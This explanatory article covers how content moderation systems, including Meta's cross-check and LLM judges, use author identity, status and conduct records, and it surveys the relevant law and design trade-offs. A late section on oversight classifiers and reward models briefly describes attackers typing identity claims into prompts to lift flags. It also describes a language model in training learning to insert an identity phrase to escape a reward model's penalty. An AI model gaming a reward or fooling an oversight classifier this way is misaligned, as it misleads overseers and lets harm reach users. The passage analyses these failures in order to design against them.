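Using the record this way also lets old mistakes cause new ones. Suppose two people each write 100 harmless posts a year. A classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of posts in the first person's dialect and 1% in the second's. The chance of getting at least one undeserved strike during the year is

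1 − 0.995^100 = 39% for the first person and 1 − 0.99^100 = 63% for the second.

Now suppose the platform introduces a judge that triples the false positive rate for anyone with a strike. The average rates for people in the two positions become

- 0.5% × (0.61 + 3 × 0.39) = 0.9%
- 1% × (0.37 + 3 × 0.63) = 2.3%

The second dialect's rate has gone from twice the first's to about two and a half times the first's, although nobody has broken a rule. The record was supposed to reflect individual conduct, but it now also reflects some of the classifier's dialect bias.

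Strikes do less damage if they expire or if the platform deletes them after a successful appeal. But many people who commented on the Board's case said they couldn't appeal a ban or never got an explanation, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. The Board also argued that temporarily blocking someone from posting would be more likely to change their behavior than some of Meta's current restrictions. For example, Instagram may take livestreaming away from users who have fewer than 1,000 followers and so never had access to it.

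### Status and Meta's cross-check program

A speaker's status, such as being famous or a major advertiser, differs from group membership and past conduct. It is weak evidence of whether a post breaks the rules, but it can affect how much attention the post gets before the platform acts.

Meta introduced the system now called cross-check in 2013 to prevent wrongful removals. By October 2021, about 660,000 users and other entities were on its lists, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. The lists included politicians, human rights defenders and valuable advertisers. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add someone to them.

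In 2021 the Wall Street Journal exposed the special treatment that Meta's cross-check program gave powerful users, and Meta then asked the Oversight Board to review the program. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes how it worked. When Meta's systems or moderators decided that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta usually removed it immediately. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up for further review. A regional team checked it first, followed by a team that could apply exceptions, such as one for newsworthy posts. Difficult cases could go to other departments and then to senior leaders. The process ended as soon as any reviewer found no violation.

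The repeated reviews made it easier for a harmful post to survive. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing such a post, the chance that at least one clears it is 1 − 0.9² = 19% after two reviews and 34% after four. Each added review gives the listed author another chance to benefit from a mistake, without giving the people harmed by the post any such chance.

Reviews took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. The longest took 222 days. When soccer star Neymar posted intimate images of someone without their consent, a backlog kept the video online for more than a day, and it received 56 million views.

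Meta defended the program by arguing that mistakes about important accounts do more damage. That is partly true, but a larger audience also increases the damage from a harmful post. If an account has 1,000 times as many readers, R and L may both be about 1,000 times as large, which leaves the threshold R/(R + L) unchanged. A large audience is a good reason to review posts faster and more carefully, but it doesn't by itself justify leaving suspected violations online.

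The extra reviews did correct many mistakes. Depending on the period, reviewers cleared between 30% and 90% of the posts they checked from listed accounts. In a newer part of the program, an algorithm chose posts from any user that seemed important or likely to be mistakes, and reviewers cleared about 70% to 80% of those they checked. (The rate for all flagged posts would probably be lower, because the algorithm looked for likely errors.)

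Many ordinary users never got this help. Reviewers had to handle listed accounts first, and if they didn't reach another user's post within a few days, Meta carried out the original decision. Only about 0.01% of all flagged content reached reviewers who could apply the full range of exceptions. Protecting listed users therefore took some review time away from other users. The Board also found that Meta hadn't shown cross-check made its decisions more accurate.

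### What has changed since 2022

The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. By mid-2023, Meta had cut a separate list of automatic exemptions from certain rules by 55%, according to the Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*. Meta had also cleared the backlog for listed accounts and reduced the time needed for 90% of new reviews by 96%, a cut that would shorten a five-day wait to about five hours.

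Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would attract attackers and encourage people to exploit the system. It also refused to remove accounts from the lists for repeated violations alone, although frequent violations can lead it to review sooner whether an account still belongs there. Trusted outside organizations can nominate people for the lists, but Meta won't disclose how many accounts it has added.

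Meta also refused the Board's suggestion to act faster on types of posts, such as those in particular languages, whose original verdicts reviewers rarely overturned. Meta replied that using past rates this way could create "an assumption of a violation before the review is conducted." It is reasonable to worry that judging a post by its language could lead to statistical discrimination. But Meta was inconsistent, since it rejected group statistics that could speed up removal while continuing to use lists of important people to delay it.

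In March 2025, the teams behind cross-check asked the Board how to protect more users. Turner reports that the discussions led to more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, a system that can send a decision to several reviewers and follow the majority. Meta bases the number of reviews on factors such as a post's views and potential harm, so an author doesn't need to be on a list to benefit. Majority voting also avoids giving the author several chances to benefit from one reviewer's mistake.

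Complaints about how Meta treats popular accounts continue. In October 2026, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that fights online antisemitism, told the Board that Meta enforces its rules inconsistently against popular accounts that repeatedly post hate. Cross-check may not be the cause, because a platform can be lenient toward popular accounts for other reasons.

CyberWell was responding to an Oversight Board inquiry into language models in moderation. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced the inquiry on October 1 and asked for evidence on bias, appeals, audits and when to involve human reviewers. The Board will also draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board's published questions include how models can analyze context without bias, but not specifically whether models should be told who the author is.

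Language models could remove one justification for the lists. Meta rationed careful review because it had too few reviewers, but a model could apply every exception to every flagged post. However, a model might introduce a bias toward status, since some LLM graders changed their verdicts when a label called the author an expert or educated. An operator that gives a model an author's follower count should test for the same effect. Aswad and colleagues have asked companies to explain how they align such models with human rights standards and to audit them regularly.

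### Which laws apply

International human rights treaties bind governments rather than companies, though other rules bind platforms directly. Meta has committed to respecting human rights, and the Board uses human rights standards to assess Meta's decisions. ECNL (2025), a civil society organization, describes these standards as a common baseline for developers, companies and regulators.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it bind a platform's content judge? |
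|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 14 | Enforcement of a platform's rules | Yes, in the EU |
| Digital Services Act, Article 23 | Suspension of frequent offenders | Yes, in the EU, with an exemption for small companies |
| GDPR, Article 9 | Sensitive personal data | Yes, for users in the EU |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions | Yes, if the effect on the person is serious enough |
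| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | Employment | Only if the judge helps make employment decisions |
| US Section 1981 | Race discrimination in contracts | Possibly, but platforms have strong defenses |

Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their moderation rules and tools, including any algorithms. They must enforce these rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. The article doesn't forbid platforms from considering who the speaker is, but a published exception for slurs that speakers apply to themselves is easier to defend as objective than a secret list of protected advertisers.

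Article 23 requires platforms to make some use of conduct records. After a warning, a platform must suspend users who frequently post *manifestly illegal* content, meaning content obviously illegal even to someone without legal training. The platform must consider the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the user posted, their seriousness and, where possible, the user's intention. Considering the share protects prolific users, since ten illegal posts among 20,000 are weaker evidence of habitual misuse than ten among 20.

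Article 23 covers suspensions, so it gives a platform no reason to treat a new post as harmful because of its author's past. It also doesn't apply to content that is legal but breaks the platform's own rules. A disputed use of a reclaimed slur will rarely be manifestly illegal.

### Sensitive data and automated decisions in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 generally prohibits processing personal data that reveals ethnicity, religion or political opinions, or that concerns sexual orientation. Exceptions include explicit consent and information that a person has manifestly made public.

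Inferences can count as sensitive data too. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing the name of someone's partner can amount to processing sensitive data, because it can reveal sexual orientation. A system that guesses from a biography whether an author is gay, or estimates ethnicity from dialect, therefore probably falls under Article 9.

An author who writes "gay" in a public biography may have made that fact public, but this doesn't let a platform use it without limit. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the EU Court of Justice held that Schrems's mention of his sexual orientation in a public discussion didn't allow Meta to use other data about it for personalized advertising. A platform that wants to use an author's group in its verdicts runs less legal risk if it asks for explicit consent and lets people refuse without penalty.

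Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law, usually with a right to human review. Even then, the decision generally can't rely on sensitive data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

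Removing one joke probably doesn't affect its author enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but banning an account that provides someone's income might. In 2024, an Amsterdam court applied the article to X after the platform automatically restricted the visibility of an account its owner used professionally. The Digital Services Act separately requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints.

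These privacy rules can make dialect bias harder to measure, because an auditor who compares groups needs to know who belongs to them. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by allowing developers of high-risk AI systems to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it after correcting the bias. But ordinary content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

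In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to developers and users of other AI systems. The EU's governments and Parliament reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 that kept the requirement of strict necessity. A platform should check the final text and its start date before relying on it. The permission covers detecting and correcting bias, so it could help a platform compare false positive rates between groups. It wouldn't let the platform give a judge each author's ethnicity for decisions about removing posts.

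### American discrimination law

In American law, *disparate treatment* means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race. The best-known rules against it concern employment, so they are only an analogy for most content judges. Section 1981, a federal law against race discrimination in contracts, is a closer fit because users have a contract with the platform.

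Platforms have two strong legal defenses. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects many of their decisions about users' content. In *Sikhs for Justice v. Facebook* (2015), a federal court relied on it to dismiss a discrimination claim over a page that Facebook had blocked in India. The First Amendment also protects many moderation choices, as the Supreme Court explained in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

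Employment law shows that a legal system can reject accurate group evidence. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The generalization was true, but the Supreme Court held that the employer couldn't apply it to individual women, many of whom would not live longer than the average man. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

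Employment tests are a closer comparison to group thresholds. Starting in 1981, the US Employment Service compared job seekers' scores on an aptitude test only with those of people from the same racial group, so two people with the same number of correct answers could get different reported scores. Congress banned this practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the act, employers may not adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for adjustments that make a test more accurate.

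This ban doesn't prevent a social media company from using separate thresholds for posts, but it can apply to an LLM that grades job applicants' written tests. If the LLM underrates answers in African American English, the employer can't fix the problem by adding points for Black applicants. It can instead look for a grader that scores answers accurately in any dialect.

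## Choosing a design and working through a case

Most builders have alternatives to putting the author's group into the verdict. The table compares six designs, which a builder can combine.

| Design | What speaks for it | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, with better labels | Needs no information about authors | False flags on reclaimed slurs persist however many labels the builder adds |
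| Conversation, target and community context | Shows how people are using the words, without asking who they are | Verdicts change when the builder attaches an unrelated thread |
| Speaker information that can only lift a flag | Never counts against an author | A growing share of the posts it clears are harmful |
| Conduct record for penalties only | Each new post gets a fresh judgment | One dialect's speakers collect more strikes that appeals later cancel |
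| Group data only in audits | Finds bias without putting anyone's group into a verdict | The same gap turns up in audit after audit |
| Human review with appeal | People can weigh facts that no rule anticipated | Queues grow, or reviewers almost always confirm the judge |

### Better labels

Better labels are a sensible place to start because a builder needs them to test every other design. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, with half the ratings coming from members of the group concerned. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members saw none, but with posts about Asian people they tended to miss harm that members saw. So using members' ratings doesn't always make a judge more lenient.

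Existing moderation tools matched the members' verdicts 63.6% of the time on average. That is hardly better than calling every post harmless, since only about 40% were toxic. A model trained on the members' ratings beat the best of these tools by 5.5%, and by 9% on posts with a conversation attached. But the existing tools hadn't trained on this dataset, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with it. Training the same model on the outsiders' ratings would show how much the members' views contributed. Another limitation is that language models wrote both the posts and the conversations.

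Even perfect labels leave a text-only judge with errors on texts that need different verdicts for different authors.

### Context in place of identity

Where a post appears can reveal some of what a judge would otherwise need to know about its author. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, trained classifiers on about 40,000 Reddit comments containing slurs or words spelled like them. In a forum about Hondas, for example, a word used elsewhere as a slur for transgender people is usually short for "transmission." One version of the classifier used only the comment, and another also used the forum's name.

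| Share classified as derogatory | Comment only | With the forum's name |
|---|---|---|
| Reclaimed uses | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| Other harmless uses of a slur | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Derogatory uses | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The name prevented false flags without letting more abuse through. But the dataset had only 553 reclaimed uses, so the name kept about 42 of them from being wrongly flagged, and overall accuracy rose only from 88.6% to 89.3%. The name also caused almost four new errors for every five it corrected.

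Kurrek and colleagues spread each forum's comments across the training and test data, so the classifier could have learned how often each forum's slurs are derogatory, which wouldn't help with a new forum. A builder can check for this by splitting the data by forum, just as they would split it by user.

A forum's name partly indicates identity, since many people who post in a forum for gay men are gay. Using the name is less intrusive than using a group label because the author chose to post there and every reader can see the name. But it misleads the judge when a harasser posts in a supportive forum, or when someone in a hostile forum objects to abuse.

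The conversation around a post can also provide context, but results are mixed. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists studies in which earlier comments, article titles or usernames raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. It also cites findings that generic context often makes little difference or worsens detection.

*Context Matters* tested whether information about a reply's recipient helps a judge recognize abuse. Details of the recipient's account, such as follower count, changed F1 by at most 0.02 when added to all the other inputs. The content of the exchange seemed more useful. A BERT model reached an F1 of 0.70 with the reply's text alone and 0.82 with the recipient's tweet and various counts and sentiment scores added. But some of these scores described the reply itself, so the gain may partly reflect a better reading of the reply.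 The labels came from Perspective API, which scores text alone, so the experiment couldn't show whether knowing who the recipient is changes the correct label.

Context doesn't cure a judge that misreads ordinary words. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of harmless news comments that didn't contain "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. The rates for a single human rater were 6% and 10%. Replies deeper in a thread address people more often, so Haiku wrongly found that toxicity rises with depth. Showing it the parent comment increased this error from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply. (The human raters hadn't seen the parent, which may explain some of the difference.)

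The context a grader sees can matter more than the choice of model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three LLM graders whether a document supported certain claims. They scored the graders on *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of unsupported claims a grader flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.50. The graders scored 0.57 to 0.59 without the document and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a stronger grader didn't make up for the missing document.

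In a related test, giving the grader a plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With only the most relevant 11% of the right document, the grader still found 98% of the errors it found with the whole document. These tests concern factual errors, so they apply to moderation only by analogy, but they suggest giving a judge the parent comment and the few messages that bear on the post instead of the author's whole history.

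### Lifting flags without adding them

An operator can let speaker information be used only to clear a post. This spares authors from suspicion based on their group, but it works only if the exception separates harmless posts from harmful ones. The exception that Chance and Chang gave ShieldGemma lowered its scores by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

Applying the exception as a separate step after the judge's verdict is safer because the operator can then count and check the posts it clears. For some systems, it is also the only option. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, two of the moderation models Chance and Chang audited, don't take the policy from the prompt, so rewording the prompt can't correct them.

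### Keeping the speaker out of the verdict

A platform can use a user's conduct record to choose a penalty and ignore it when judging a new post. For rules about speech, ignoring the record may not reduce accuracy much, since information about users improved the Gazzetta judge only slightly. For scam links, the judge should consider the record when deciding whether a post breaks the rules, at least until it can inspect the linked page.

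A platform can also use group data only for audits. Volunteers might state their group, and auditors could compare error rates across groups without giving that information to the judge. If auditors find that the judge removes too many posts by gay authors, retraining may reduce those errors, but not where identical words need different verdicts depending on who wrote them.

Human reviewers can read the thread, ask the author and notice that a word's meaning has changed. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that deliberation, appeals and the interpretation of a community's values are part of moderation, and that using LLMs partly removes people from this work. The paper also warns that a model's decisions reflect past rather than current usage. Appeals catch only wrongful removals, because an author whose harmful post stays up has no reason to appeal.

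### A case with 10,000 posts

Suppose 10,000 posts contain a slur, and in-group authors wrote 6,000 of them. Dorn and colleagues' annotators judged 15.5% of posts by in-group authors and 82.4% of posts by out-group authors to be harmful. At those rates, 930 in-group posts and 3,296 out-group posts are harmful, and the other 5,774 are harmless. A judge that flags every post catches all the harmful posts but wrongly flags the 5,774 harmless ones.

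The operator adds a signal of the author's group, such as a guess based on the biography, and lifts the flag from every post whose author appears to be in-group. If the signal is right 75% of the time for both groups, it clears 4,500 in-group posts and, by mistake, 1,000 out-group posts:

misses = 4,500 × 0.155 + 1,000 × 0.824 ≈ 1,522

false flags = 1,500 × 0.845 + 3,000 × 0.176 ≈ 1,796.

Once people learn what the signal is, some out-group authors will imitate it. Suppose the share of out-group authors who show it rises from 25% to 60%. The operator then clears 2,400 of their posts, and misses rise to about 2,675.

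| Design | False flags | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every post | 5,774 | 0 | 5,774 |
| Leave every post up | 0 | 4,226 | 4,226 |
| Lift flags on the 75% signal | 1,796 | 1,522 | 3,317 |
| The same, when 60% of outsiders show the signal | 1,549 | 2,675 | 4,224 |
| Lift flags on the author's true group | 704 | 930 | 1,634 |

With this much imitation, using the signal produces almost exactly as many errors as leaving every post up.

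The harm shares come from deliberately ambiguous texts, so the effects would be smaller on ordinary posts. The 75% figure is also uncertain. Tedeschini and Fasulo's model for inferring authors' ties to the LGBTQ+ community matched another language model's guesses 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish. Always answering "no" would have matched about 60% of those guesses.

The calculation also assumes that the signal is unrelated to harm within each group, but harassers have more reason than other outsiders to imitate it. If all 2,400 out-group posts with the signal were harmful, misses would reach about 3,098. About 45% of the posts with the signal would then be harmful, compared with 36% of those without it, so the signal would be evidence of harm rather than of harmless use.

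The signal looks more valuable with the crude judge than it would with a good judge. The same harm shares imply that at least 66.9% of the texts need different verdicts for the two kinds of author. If the share is exactly 66.9%, a judge that read every text perfectly could settle the other 33.1% without knowing the author. That would leave 6,690 disputed posts, meaning posts whose verdict depends on the author, and 2,676 of them would be by outsiders. Leaving all the disputed posts up would cause 2,676 misses and no false flags, which is fewer errors than the crude judge makes with the signal. Using the signal on only the disputed posts would reduce the errors to about 1,673. Improving how the judge reads text therefore comes first, and a signal can still help afterward.

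### How costs decide

The number of errors settles the choice only if both kinds are equally bad. As before, let R be the cost of a false flag and L the cost of a miss. Lifting flags is cheaper than flagging everything when

1,522 × L < (5,774 − 1,796) × R, or L < 2.6 × R.

It is cheaper than leaving everything up when

1,796 × R < (4,226 − 1,522) × L, or L > 0.66 × R.

The next table gives these limits before and after outsiders imitate the signal, assuming harmful and harmless outsiders are equally likely to do so.

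| Cheapest design | Cost of a miss, in false flags: before imitation | After imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every post up | Less than 0.66 | Less than 1.0 |
| Lift flags on the signal | 0.66 to 2.6 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Flag every post | More than 2.6 | More than 1.6 |

A platform that considers a false flag four times as bad as a miss should flag a post only if it is at least 80% likely to be harmful. It should leave all these posts up, because even among those without the signal, only about 60% are harmful. If it considers a miss twice as bad as a false flag, it should lift flags from posts with the signal at first and stop once imitation spreads. If harassers are the only imitators, lifting flags isn't the best choice, however the platform weighs misses against false flags.

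Before imitation, 4,500 posts keep their flags. If human reviewers read all of them with the thread and are right 90% of the time, false flags fall from 1,796 to about 180, while misses rise from 1,522 to about 1,792. With appeals, reviewers would read fewer posts, but only the authors who appeal would benefit.

### Oversight classifiers and reward models

For an oversight classifier, suppose again that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as refusing an honest user. If the 10,000 posts were requests with the same mix of harm, lifting flags would avoid 3,978 wrongful refusals but cause 1,522 misses. Avoiding those refusals would make up for fewer than four misses. The classifier should therefore lift a flag only on evidence that attackers can rarely obtain, such as a verified credential, and not on a claim typed into a prompt.

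If the phrase "as a gay man" removed a reward model's penalty for a slur, the language model in training would learn to imitate gay speakers by writing it, just as it can learn to claim expertise. The language model doesn't belong to the group, so the exception for group members has no justification here. The reward model needs the user's side of the conversation so that it can favor an answer that correctly interprets a reclaimed slur over one that scolds the user for it.

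Kumar and colleagues show how poor feedback can make a system worse. When two language models revised their answers using reports from a grader that hadn't seen the instructions, the share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the models to revise raised the share from 84% to 87%. The experiment involved revision, not training, but a reward model without the relevant context could do similar damage.

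A reward model can also learn what a particular community values. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognize the comments that 15 Reddit communities had upvoted most. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had an AUROC of 0.58 given only the comment, 0.61 with a description of the community and 0.62 with the parent comment as well. Small models trained on each community's own votes averaged 0.74, but one trained on all the communities together reached 0.73. Most of the advantage over GPT-4o therefore came from training on votes, and little from training a separate model for each community. Upvotes measure popularity, so a developer shouldn't treat them as evidence that an answer is harmless or true.

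### What to record and re-test

Operators should run new tests when they replace a judge, and some will have to replace theirs soon because Perspective API shuts down at the end of 2026. Overall agreement with human labels isn't enough to choose a successor. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, one version of Haiku agreed with human raters better than Gemma did, but its scores wrongly showed toxicity rising deeper in a thread, while Gemma's correctly showed a slight fall.

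After launch, the operator should:

- **Log each decision.** Record the model version, written policy, threshold, context and speaker information, so that someone can repeat the verdict.
- **Check lifted flags.** Have people label 400 randomly chosen cleared posts each month. In the case above, imitation would raise the harmful share from 28% to 39%, well beyond the margin of error of about five points. Stop lifting flags when the share exceeds R/(R + L), which is 33% if a miss is twice as bad as a false flag.
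- **Sample all posts, including those the judge left up.** Compare false positive rates and recall by dialect, and for new and established accounts.
- **Swap the author.** Run the same texts, including reclaimed slurs and jokes about unrelated groups, with different speaker information.
- **Swap the context.** Attach unrelated threads to a few hundred posts and count the changed verdicts.
- **Count appeals as well as reversals.** If one group rarely appeals, its reversals will understate the judge's mistakes.
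- **Repeat the tests before changing the model, policy or threshold.** Run the old judge twice on the same posts to measure its ordinary variation. Haiku changed 2.4% of its flags when it labeled the same comments again.
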